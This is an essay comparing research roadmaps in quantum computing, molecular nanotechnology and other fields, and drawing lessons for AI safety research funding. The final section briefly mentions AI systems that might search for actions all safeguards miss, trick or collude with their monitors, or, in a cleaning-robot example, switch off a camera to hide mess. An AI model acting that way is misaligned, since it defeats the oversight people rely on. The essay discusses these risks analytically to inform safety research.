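DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, investigates whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines a useful computer as one whose computational value exceeds its cost. In the first stage, a company can receive up to $1 million to describe a plausible machine. In the second, it can receive up to $15 million to produce a research plan, identify the risks and say which prototypes would reduce them. In the third, worth up to $300 million, a government team checks whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it would work.

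DARPA has assessed more than 20 organisations. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into the final stage, where Microsoft and PsiQuantum already were. Google is still in the first stage, but companies entered at different times, so a company's stage is a poor guide to its technical progress.

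DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because different approaches face different obstacles. Each company's chance could still be low. If the six in the final stage had equal and independent chances, about 11% each would be enough for a 50% chance of at least one success.

Their chances are not fully independent, though, because every company needs customers whose problems justify the cost of its machine. DARPA acknowledged in its March 2026 call for proposals that in most cases nobody had rigorously compared the suggested quantum applications with the best ordinary methods. A machine could pass every engineering test and still not meet DARPA's definition of useful.

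### Drexler's proposal

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed in 1981 that people could learn to design proteins, use them to build simple molecular machines, and use those to build better ones. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous. The eventual aim was an assembler, a machine that would hold reactive molecules and press them against a workpiece so that each bonded where the designer wanted it. Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for this, although the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining.

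In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler used standard physics to argue that such a machine could work. One worry was that heat would shake its arm too much. The typical size of this motion is

σ = √(kT ÷ s)

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would shake by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. This answers the worry about heat. It does not show that chemists can make the arm, or that the intended reaction will happen reliably when the molecules meet.

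### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, criticized the idea of molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms around the place where the bond forms. Smalley argued that the "fingers" needed to control all these atoms would not fit in that space, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. He also calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make a mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. Making a useful amount would therefore require enormous numbers of assemblers, which people at the time expected to copy themselves.

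Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. He said a machine could hold one reactive molecule and let it react by ordinary chemistry, much as the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, brings its ingredients together. In their final exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating machines.

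Experiments had already undermined Smalley's broadest claim. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can sense and move single atoms, to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a chosen iron atom. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used mechanical force to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. But each experiment slowly made or broke only a few bonds, while a factory would have to make vast numbers of them with very few errors. Neither Smalley nor Drexler had shown whether that was possible.

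### Federal nanotechnology and the 2007 roadmap

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It defined its subject mainly by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where new properties appear. This definition covered catalysts, coatings and much of materials science. Even ordinary memory chips were due to come within the range in 2004, when their line spacing would fall to 90 nanometres. Federal agencies have since spent more than $40 billion under the initiative, almost none of it on assemblers.

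Congress passed a nanotechnology law in 2003. An earlier version of the bill would have required a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law required one on the feasibility of molecular self-assembly, an established subject in which molecules arrange themselves. *A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, nevertheless considered Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing. It found that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates or speeds such manufacturing might achieve, or which research would lead there. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that connected with the theory.

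The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, and Battelle, a non-profit organisation that helps to run American national laboratories, published *Productive Nanosystems* in 2007. This roadmap avoided self-replicating assemblers and started from existing techniques. One route would extend the use of microscope tips to place atoms on surfaces. The other would use DNA and proteins, which can assemble themselves into precise structures, as frameworks for other components. The roadmap suggested useful products along the way, but no agency had committed to funding the work. By contrast, ARDA had commissioned the quantum roadmap and joined the U.S. Army Research Office in inviting proposals to build quantum computers.

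### What researchers built afterwards

A few funders did support parts of the programme. From 2008 DARPA and the state of Texas gave about $10 million to a group led by Zyvex Labs, a company working on manufacturing with microscope tips. The British government gave Philip Moriarty at Nottingham about £1.7 million to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures, as Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had proposed. His group learned to flip individual pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force, but did not build diamond.

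The biological route did much better, mostly with money meant for other purposes. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group built an assembly line from DNA, in which a walking molecule collected gold particles from DNA machines along its path. In 2013 David Leigh's group made a small molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than a ribosome. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines, and David Baker shared the 2024 prize for designing new proteins, which Drexler had proposed as the first step. None of these devices can make a better version of itself or produce materials on an industrial scale.

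The work closest to Drexler's original idea still involves only single reactions. In 2025 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, where Freitas and Merkle have worked, reported using specially designed molecules on a silicon surface to pull individual hydrogen atoms off a microscope tip. The reaction was repeatable, which matters because chemists had long struggled to determine the exact shape of their tips.

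### Why the outcomes differed

Drexler's factory may be much harder to build than a quantum computer, or impossible in the form he imagined. Two cases are too few to rule that out. But some of the other explanations fit the history better than the rest.

Agreed criteria helped quantum researchers choose among types of hardware, as nuclear magnetic resonance shows. But the criteria alone cannot have been enough to attract money. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a detailed specification of nine molecular tools and the reactions for making and using them, and it did not lead to a large programme. Their specification also came from supporters of one design, whereas physicists with rival designs all accepted DiVincenzo's criteria.

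Theorems probably mattered more, because Shor's algorithm showed that a large quantum computer could do something valuable and the threshold theorem gave experimenters a target error rate. Drexler could calculate how much a molecular arm would shake, but he had no comparable result for the error rate of a whole factory, which was the gap the National Research Council identified. Still, Dyakonov's complaint about the threshold theorem's assumptions was reasonable until experimenters tested the theorem on a real machine.

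Both fields had intermediate experiments, so these alone cannot explain the difference between the fields. Some of the quantum experiments were weak. As Dyakonov pointed out, the teams that factored 15 had simplified the algorithm using the fact that 15 is 3 times 5. But two connected qubits have few uses except as a step towards a larger machine, so their funders usually wanted the computer. In molecular nanotechnology, designed proteins are valuable as medicines, so their funders had no reason to continue towards a molecular factory.

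Drexler puts much of the blame on the name "nanotechnology". In *Radical Abundance* (2013) and earlier essays, he argues that the vision of molecular manufacturing won public support for nanotechnology, and that researchers in other fields then took the name and the funding. In his account, the leaders of the federal programme rejected the original goal partly because fears of runaway self-replicating machines threatened their funding. The 2003 bill gives this some support, since the change in wording removed molecular manufacturing from the study.

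Drexler's critics think funding went elsewhere because other researchers had better experiments. Richard Jones, a British physicist, argued that Drexler's rigid machines were badly suited to a scale where everything shakes and surfaces stick together, and that soft designs like those in living cells were more promising. The later success of DNA and protein engineering supports Jones's view, although Drexler had also suggested starting with proteins. The British grant paid for a direct test of Drexler's ideas and progress was slow, which is some evidence that the name was not the only problem. But the grant was only a few million pounds, so its results can't show what a programme as large as the quantum one would have achieved.

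Quantum researchers also applied their label loosely. Physicists who had studied nuclear spins for years began to describe the same work as research on qubits, and Dyakonov joked that "every physical object has become a qubit". This did less damage than in nanotechnology because a quantum computer still had an agreed definition, so a funder could ask how the work would help to build one. The official definition of nanotechnology was a range of sizes, which a programme could satisfy without progress towards a molecular factory.

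The best explanation for why quantum research survived its missed deadlines is that it had a government buyer. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, so many American agencies supported the field largely because it might help them make and break codes. They had reason to continue after the 2007 and 2012 deadlines passed because a rival country might gain these abilities first. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) considered the possibility that the first commercial use would need far more qubits than anyone could soon build, in which case the field would depend on government or other backers. Government support continues, and *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) includes a conditional $150 million loan to PsiQuantum.

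Quantum computing has created a market for one of the techniques in the 2007 roadmap. Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company in the second stage of DARPA's programme, makes its qubits by using a microscope tip to remove hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and putting phosphorus atoms in the gaps. Zyvex now sells equipment for this kind of work.

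## What separates the cases that helped from those that hindered

The quantum and nanotechnology roadmaps differed in their criteria, theory and buyers, so comparing those two alone cannot show which difference mattered most. Comparing the twelve plans summarised in the table helps a little. "Theory" means how well researchers understood the subject when the plan began, and "horizon" means how far ahead the plan extended.

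| Case | Theory | Checker | Who wrote it | Who held the money | Horizon | Revision | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems | Strong | Proof, judged by experts | One mathematician | Nobody | A century, loosely | None | Prestige for hard questions | A 14-year error over problem 12 |
| Millennium Prize Problems | Strong | Proof and general acceptance | A private foundation | The same foundation | None | Rules only | Public attention | Disputes over credit |
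| Chip roadmaps | Strong | Physical measurements | Engineers from rival firms | Firms and governments | 15 years | Every year or two | Suppliers ready together | Perhaps fewer alternatives to silicon CMOS |
| Strategic Computing | Weak | Public demonstrations | DARPA officials | DARPA | 10 years | Improvised | Speech and planning software | A vehicle built for demonstrations |
| DARPA speech tests | Partial | Error rate on hidden data | A DARPA manager | DARPA | About a year | New tasks over time | Results that people could compare | All word errors count equally |
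| Astronomy surveys | Strong | None for the ranking | Volunteer committees | Congress and agencies | 10 years | Each decade, with a midterm review | A united case for funding | Overruns that squeeze small projects |
| Grand Challenges in Global Health | Mixed | Trials, years later | A board of 20 experts | Gates Foundation | 5 years at first | Small grants from 2007 | Dengue control | Heat-stable vaccines of little use |
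| Protein prediction contest | Partial | Hidden protein shapes | The organisers | Each team's own backers | 2 years | New categories | Trusted evidence of progress | Less attention to how proteins fold |
| War on Cancer | Weak | Death rates, very slow | Campaigners and Congress | National Cancer Institute | 5 years in the slogan | Outside review | Oncogenes | Poor contract research |
| Human Genome Project | Strong | Bases, cost and accuracy | Agencies and scientists | The agencies and a charity | 15 years | Every 3 to 5 years | A public sequence | Medical promises made too early |
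| Quantum roadmap of 2002 | Strong | Error rates | A panel of experts | Government agencies | 10 years | Once, in 2004 | Common criteria for rival hardware | Dates a decade too early |
| Nanotechnology roadmap of 2007 | Disputed | None for the whole factory | Two non-profit bodies | Nobody committed | No funded deadline | None | A list of intermediate steps | Little direct effect |

### Patterns and exceptions

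Plans did best where researchers could measure their progress at short intervals. Genome centres counted bases, chipmakers measured line widths, and speech researchers tracked their error rates. Cancer campaigners had only the death rate, which takes decades to respond. The clearest exception is DARPA's self-driving vehicle of the 1980s, which beat its numerical target shortly before DARPA cancelled it. A measure has to be close to the real goal as well as quick, but this one was speed on a familiar road, so frequent measurement made the team better at demonstrations.

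Strong theory seems to help too, but it usually came with a quick checker, so the most informative cases are those with only one of the two. In this small sample, the checker matters more. Nobody had a full theory of speech or of how proteins fold, but hidden tests showed which methods worked, and both fields advanced a long way. Astronomers have excellent theory but no way to check a ranking of their questions, and their surveys have a mixed record.

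Plans had more effect when an organisation with a budget adopted them. Research consortia reorganised their programmes around the chip roadmap, whereas no agency committed to the nanotechnology roadmap. Hilbert's list is the exception. He could offer only prestige, which may have been enough because mathematicians don't need a new laboratory to change topic. Money did not guarantee good work. The cancer institute's virus programme was well funded, but its contractors helped to review their own research.

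Regular revision helped the genome planners, who reset their targets as the laboratories learned what they could do. It helped the chip planners less, since some of their later forecasts were worse than earlier ones. Revision can also hide failure unless readers see the old target beside the new one, because a company can keep meeting its dates by redefining a machine each time it falls behind.

The plans with the most influence often did the most damage. Hilbert's standing probably prolonged the error in his twelfth problem, and large missions ranked highly in a survey can take money meant for small ones. The protein contest is an exception. Researchers organised much of their field around it for decades with little visible harm. One likely reason is that the organisers fixed the test and let entrants choose their methods.

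Twelve cases that differ in so many ways cannot establish causes, and the sample includes only cases well known enough to have been studied. Whether a case helped or hindered also depends on what one counts as success. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* calls President Clinton's support for nanotechnology a winning bet, although almost none of the money went to Drexler's original goal. General theories of how science develops draw on a wider range of fields, so they offer a partial check on these patterns.

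### The finalisation thesis

In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn asked when society can set goals for a science without damaging it. They called this goal-setting "finalisation", from the Latin *finis*, meaning a purpose or end. Building on Kuhn, they divided the development of a typical science into three phases.

1. **Exploration.** No theory is strong enough to organise the field, as in chemistry before Lavoisier or genetics before the double helix. Researchers experiment, classify and propose competing theories. Outsiders can attract them to a practical problem, but no theory tells anyone what to study next.
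2. **Theory-building.** A central theory now generates its own problems in a definite order. Outside goals would pull researchers away from completing it.
3. **Finalisation.** The basic theory is finished, and its own problems no longer determine where research should go. Society can then choose a goal, and researchers develop new special theories to reach it.

The last phase involves more than applying known results. Aircraft designers, for example, had the basic equations of fluid flow but still needed new theories of turbulence and of the air close to a wing. The goal of designing aircraft influenced which theories researchers developed.

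The thesis fits the contrast between cancer research and the genome project fairly well. The group placed cancer research in the exploratory phase, when outside concern can bring in money but cannot direct discovery. The virus programme produced valuable knowledge, but mostly about genes rather than the infections researchers were looking for. The genome planners could set production targets because the basic chemistry was already reliable.

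*Finalization in Science* (1983), a collection of essays on the thesis, calls a theory finished, or "closed", when small changes no longer improve it and only a major change to its whole structure would. The idea caused a bitter debate in Germany between 1976 and 1982. Some opponents feared it would justify political control of research. The main philosophical objection was that the group had not shown that any theory is complete in an interesting sense.

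That objection is serious, because planners who cannot tell whether a theory is closed do not know when to start steering research. The equations of fluid flow date from the nineteenth century, but mathematicians learned only in 2026 that the solutions can break down under a smooth outside force. It is easier to defend a weaker version of the thesis, that a theory may be good enough for one purpose long before it is complete, as Dennard's rules for shrinking transistors were for about 30 years.

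Even the weaker version does not fit every case. DARPA's speech tests and the protein contest set goals for fields whose theory was far from finished, and both succeeded. In each, a good test partly filled the role that the Starnberg group expected theory to fill.

### Polanyi's argument for uncoordinated choice

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, opposed steering basic science at any stage. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group must finish quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces fit together. If each works alone with a full copy, the group does hardly better than its best member. The fastest method is to let everyone work in sight of the others, so that when one person fits a piece, the others can see what to try next.

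Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate by reading one another's results, and that a central director would limit the group to what the director alone can see. He also thinks nobody can plan far ahead, because each step depends on discoveries not yet made. He recalls a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked for practical uses of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He concludes that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

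The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi because, although Einstein could not have foreseen it in 1905, physicists understood enough by the 1940s for a government to set the goal and reach it in a few years. He accepts that scientists may willingly take up public tasks in an emergency, and he excludes the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories. These exceptions limit his argument to basic research in universities.

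Polanyi also describes a problem list that failed. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to identify neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, including one in analytical chemistry. Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there ever mentioned that recommendation to him.

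Polanyi preferred to let universities appoint the best person available, whatever their subject. Manchester had done this with its chair of physics, which went in turn to leading researchers on spectra, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. Polanyi regarded the Royal Society's failure as proof that no central authority can do better. But the society could only make recommendations, so its failure is much weaker evidence than he thought. It shows that advice achieves little when nobody has to act on it.

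The jigsaw analogy also assumes that every helper can see at once whether a piece fits. In science, Polanyi thought, shared standards let each researcher judge work in neighbouring specialities, and these overlapping judgments link the whole of science together. Young fields may lack such standards, and researchers who do not agree on what counts as a good result cannot coordinate in this way. This is a problem for Polanyi's free scientists as well as for planners.

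The analogy also doesn't cover work that needs many pieces to be ready at the same time, such as the machines and materials for a new generation of chips. Hartl (2012) reasonably argues in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* that Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science deserve attention, but that his main conclusions should be more moderate.

### Weinberg's criteria

Polanyi's approach gives little help to a government choosing between a particle accelerator and a research ship. Alvin Weinberg, who worked at the nuclear research centre Oak Ridge National Laboratory, starts *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964) from the fact that scientists will eventually want more money than society can give them, which forces choices between fields that have little in common.

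Weinberg proposed two internal criteria, which specialists can judge: whether the field is ripe for progress, and whether its researchers are good. He also proposed three external criteria, which concern the field's value to others. Technological merit is its usefulness for practical ends, scientific merit is its contribution to neighbouring sciences, and social merit is its value for human welfare. He gave the external criteria more weight because a field can have excellent people and interesting problems without justifying its cost to everyone else.

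Weinberg then graded five fields. He rated molecular biology highest, with an A+ for scientific merit. He thought nuclear energy deserved strong support for its practical benefits. High-energy physics had the best people and plenty of problems to work on, but he thought it was of little use to other scientists and had essentially no bearing on welfare or technology. He found crewed spaceflight remote from human affairs.

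Physicists objected to Weinberg's grades more than to his criteria. In Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964), *Two open letters*, Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, accepted all three external criteria but rejected Weinberg's verdict on high-energy physics, Weisskopf's own field. DiVincenzo's criteria for quantum computers were more useful for settling arguments because experimenters could test whether a device met them.

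Another weakness is that Weinberg's grade for nuclear energy depended on an optimistic estimate from inside his own field, much as astronomers' rankings have depended on early cost estimates. He believed that reactors able to use the world's huge reserves of uranium and thorium could be ready within 10 or 15 years, for a tenth of the effort going into crewed spaceflight. Such reactors still supply very little of the world's electricity.

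His remarks on psychology, economics and the other behavioural sciences are the most relevant to young fields. He thought the researchers were able and their subject was important, but he doubted that they knew how to attack their main problems. Because they lacked "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure", he thought their budgets were rightly tiny. Small budgets would protect a funder from waste, but they could also keep a field immature, because researchers may need money to find those points of departure.

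### Why the Moon landing is a poor model

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the Moon could not give all its citizens safety, health and good schools. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (Issues in Science and Technology) explains his answer in a review of Mazzucato's *Mission Economy* (2021), which takes the Apollo programme as a model. The people running Apollo largely agreed on the aim, could build on technology that already worked, could easily tell success from failure, and could define success separately for each component. But even experts disagree about what is going on with poverty and what would count as a solution.

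Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, point to another difference. The government designed and paid for the Moon rockets and was in effect their only customer. Power companies, farmers and drivers worldwide have to be persuaded to adopt clean energy, and most of them already own something cheaper or more reliable. The Gates Foundation had the same difficulty with heat-stable vaccines.

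Mowery and his co-authors find American agricultural research a better guide. Federal and state governments shared the funding, and research stations adapted the work to local soils, crops and climate. Every study they cite found a high return. The research was public and had a practical purpose but no single central plan, which places it between Polanyi's position and the Apollo model.

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) tries to explain why medicine has advanced so much further than teaching. He thinks understanding and experiment strengthen each other. Aircraft designers could try a wing in a wind tunnel, learn quickly and cheaply whether it worked, and expect a similar result in the air. Their tests improved the theory, which suggested better wings.

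Researchers in education cannot easily start this cycle. A method that succeeds in one school often fails in the next, because nobody can specify exactly what the first teachers did or which local conditions mattered. Lasting effects on pupils may also take years to appear. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson still saw little progress in how people educate children.

Medicine sometimes had an advantage even without better theory. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. Lime juice is a specific substance, so anyone could repeat the treatment, and the result was easy to see. This case counts against a strict version of the finalisation thesis and supports the pattern in the table, where a good test could partly make up for weak theory.

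Nelson calls heavy spending on improving practice a poor bet when understanding is weak, but he does not simply recommend more basic science. Brain research, for example, produces precise findings because it takes place under controlled conditions, but those conditions are so unlike a classroom that the findings give teachers little guidance. He suggests that people may first have to change the practice itself so that they can experiment on it.

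Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson later turned this into three rules, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* (2008) summarises. Research is likely to solve a social problem quickly if a technology contains most of the link between cause and effect, if people can judge its results by uncontroversial criteria, and if a standard technical core already exists to improve. Vaccines meet all three rules, and methods of teaching children to read meet none. When a problem does not meet these rules, Sarewitz and Nelson would still fund research but describe it as exploration with a significant chance of failure, unlike the campaigners who promised a cancer cure by 1976.

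### Do ambitious objectives mislead?

Nelson wants goals that people can measure progress towards. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that such measurements can mislead when the goal is distant, because the necessary steps often look nothing like the goal. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, for instance, but the engineers who developed the tubes wanted better radios. Someone who judged every invention by its resemblance to a computer would have rejected vacuum tubes.

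Their best evidence comes from a simulated robot in a maze. One program repeatedly kept and varied the robots that finished closest to the exit. This usually failed, because robots scored well by ending in a dead end near the exit, while the correct route first led away from it. Another program ignored the exit and kept robots that finished somewhere new. On the harder maze, rewarding closeness solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and rewarding novelty solved it in 39.

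The maze had walls, however, so a robot that kept looking for new places would eventually reach the exit. When Stanley and Lehman opened the outer wall, robots could wander away indefinitely, and the search for novelty rarely found the exit either. Science is more like the open maze, because there are countless new results to pursue. Funders who reward novelty still need some idea of what they want in order to choose among them.

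Stanley and Lehman accept objectives that are only a step or so away, so their argument doesn't count against many of the historical plans. The genome laboratories, for example, sequenced yeast and a worm before taking on human DNA. The protein contest is a harder case for their argument, because its organisers used a distant goal for 26 years and the field did not get permanently stuck. The contest's scoring gave credit for partly correct shapes, and many teams tried different methods at once. DARPA's self-driving vehicle fits the argument better, because its speed rose while its vision stayed poor.

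Stories such as that of the vacuum tube also suffer from survivorship bias, since few people retell the detours that led nowhere.

### What studies of grants and prizes found

Myers estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists do. He used 453 calls for research on specified topics that the US National Institutes of Health issued between 2006 and 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's previous work, then modelled the decision to apply, allowing for calls being less attractive when many others are likely to apply.

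In the 2018 version of the paper, Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he calls a qualitatively small change, takes four times the money, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting amount of about $330,000. At that rate, moving 50 scientists would cost around $50 million more a year. A larger change of field could cost much more, but the estimate for small moves is a poor guide to large ones.

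It is less certain whether the money is well spent. The 2018 version found that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits, which is less favourable to targeted grants than what the 2020 version found. The estimate of what it costs to move researchers to new topics is firmer than either version's findings on the benefits.

Prizes can attract effort for far less money. The Royal Agricultural Society's cash prizes between 1839 and 1939 totaled just over £1 million in 2008 pounds, according to an early draft by Brunt and colleagues. That is about £70 for each of the 15,032 entries. Brunt and colleagues found that medals mattered more than cash, perhaps because medals helped manufacturers sell machines to farmers.

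The prizes had the clearest effect on the number of entries, and the study also found an effect on the quality of patents. It is less clear how much of the new work would not have happened without the prizes. One version of the paper concludes that a shift of existing effort cannot explain the increase in innovation, while another concludes that it explains part of it. The cost was low partly because most entrants already made farm machinery, so the prizes encouraged them to improve their products rather than to learn a new subject.

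A 2025 study in *Science* examined what might be lost when a funder supports only the proposals its reviewers like best. Clancy describes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* how he, Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues used review scores to identify the lowest-scoring 40% of grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, which a smaller budget would have eliminated. They found that some new drugs approved since 2000 had links to that research, so a low score did not prove that a project was dispensable. But a link does not show that a drug depended on the grant, and the study did not compare targeted funding with scientists' own choice of topic.

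These methods would work badly in a small field. Suppose that 10% of researchers would change topic anyway and that a new grant programme raises this to 20%. A study would need about 200 researchers who were offered grants and 200 who were not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A small field may not have 400 researchers, and those without an offer would hear about the programme from colleagues and might change their plans too, which would hide part of its effect.

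The lack of an agreed measure is a deeper problem than small numbers. Brunt and colleagues could count patents, and Clancy and colleagues could count approved drugs. Neither measure is perfect, but most people accept that a better reaper or a new medicine is worth having. In a field without such a measure, even a very large study could show only how many researchers had moved to the new topic, and specialists would still disagree about whether they should have moved.

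## What carries over to AI safety

AI safety is a small field with no agreed measure of success. It also lacks much of what helped the earlier plans. It has little basic theory, only some of its problems have a way to check proposed solutions, and no funder can direct the whole field.

Some researchers are trying to supply the missing theory. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results but can also make unwanted traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures cause this. Earlier discussion relied mostly on qualitative arguments. The field also lacks agreed definitions, as Song, Xue and colleagues found when they combined earlier research agendas in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They supplied a glossary but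 did not claim that its definitions were better.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the assumptions behind each approach. The most common approach, improving a model's behaviour step by step with more training, relies on about a dozen, including that AI will improve fairly smoothly and that it will be hard for a model to deceive people at its first attempt. Many other researchers doubt that this approach will be enough. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it, compared with 10 to 50 on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

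AI companies have the most practical authority, because they own the leading models and employ many of the researchers. But safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large companies that Arb Research compared. Charities and government institutes also fund safety research, but they do not control the models. Even a company may not direct its own researchers closely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on."

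### Are researchers working on the wrong problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used to hope that his field would soon acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he calls that hope "basically dead". He compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

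Wentworth explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another topic. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. He produces some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see his output but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, an example of Goodhart's law in which visible output is the proxy for reducing risk.

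The story shows how a field could drift towards easy problems, but not that AI safety has done so. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, and he mostly assumes, rather than argues, that the field has failed. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate and keep them mostly separate from the existing field. That might protect them from its fashions, but in Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, they would be working out of sight of most of the other helpers.

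*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the opposing view that safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another and fixing the gaps, as in aviation, and seldom depends on one great discovery. It estimates that steam-engine safety took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that the Moon landings, including the rocketry that led up to them, took more than three million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, with a middle estimate of 10,000, and may be 10 to 20% finished. Dividing the middle estimate by that percentage gives a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which would make AI safety harder than steam-engine safety but far easier than the Moon landings. These figures are very rough, since AI models produced the estimates of effort and the percentage is a guess.

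The two sides disagree mainly about whether several imperfect precautions together give much more protection than one. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same actions, 100 in 1,000 do. A capable AI system might search for actions that all three miss, whereas a boiler can't search for a weakness shared by its safety valve and its inspector. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a problem list from 2025, warns that a monitor may fail mainly when the AI it watches is misbehaving, because that AI may be tricking the monitor or colluding with it.

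AI safety can make progress even if it is pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn made a partial exception for fields that serve an outside need, and engineers fitted safety valves to boilers before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Layered precautions seem a good approach to accidents and human misuse. Wentworth's criticism is stronger when applied to the assumption that these precautions will also work against a system much cleverer than its supervisors.

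### Five borrowed formats

AI safety researchers and funders have tried most of the formats that older sciences used.

| Format and example | Aim | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem list: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Turn worries about AI accidents into five research problems | None attached | Heavy citation; some of its terms became standard |
| Prize: contest on eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | Find a way to train a model to report what it knows | $274,000 in awards | 32 prizes for 197 proposals, but no solution |
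| Deadline: OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023) | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | A promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
| DARPA-style programme: ARIA's Safeguarded AI (2024) | Give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do | £59 million | ARIA changed the plan and now concentrates on mathematical tools |
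| Consensus document: the Singapore Consensus (2025) | Identify shared research priorities | None attached | Broad agreement; effect on research unknown |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase while crossing a room, or switch off its camera so that it saw no mess. One of the paper's five problems was "scalable oversight", which then meant training the robot properly when people could check its work only occasionally. Anthropic's 2025 list has a section with the same name, but it covers the much harder problem of overseeing AI systems whose work may be too advanced for people to judge at all. As with Hilbert, it is hard to separate the list's influence from that of its authors. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and a third author, Paul Christiano, founded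 the Alignment Research Center, which ran the 2022 contest.

The contest cost about $1,400 per proposal, which made it a cheap way to get people thinking about a neglected problem. It had no objective way to check proposals. The judges looked for a situation in which each proposed method would fail, but a promising idea could win a prize even if the judges found one. The contest was therefore more like the agricultural society's awards for the best machine of the year than like a Millennium Prize.

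OpenAI's deadline would have fallen in July 2027. The company planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do most of the remaining work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike complained publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. Arb Research found no named successor in 2025. Unlike the campaign to cure cancer by 1976, OpenAI's plan ended before anyone could learn whether its goal was achievable. This happened because the company that set the deadline also decided whether to keep funding the work.

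ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, began its programme with a plan for an AI "gatekeeper", which would let another AI system act only after proving that the action met a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. The gatekeeper would serve as a checker, but someone would still have to show that the model matched the real world. ARIA later dropped a plan to fund a new organisation to develop specialised AI for this purpose, because general-purpose models were improving quickly enough to do the job. It put more effort into the mathematical tools those models would need. The gatekeeper remains unproven, but the programme adapted as AI changed, which a published list cannot do by itself.

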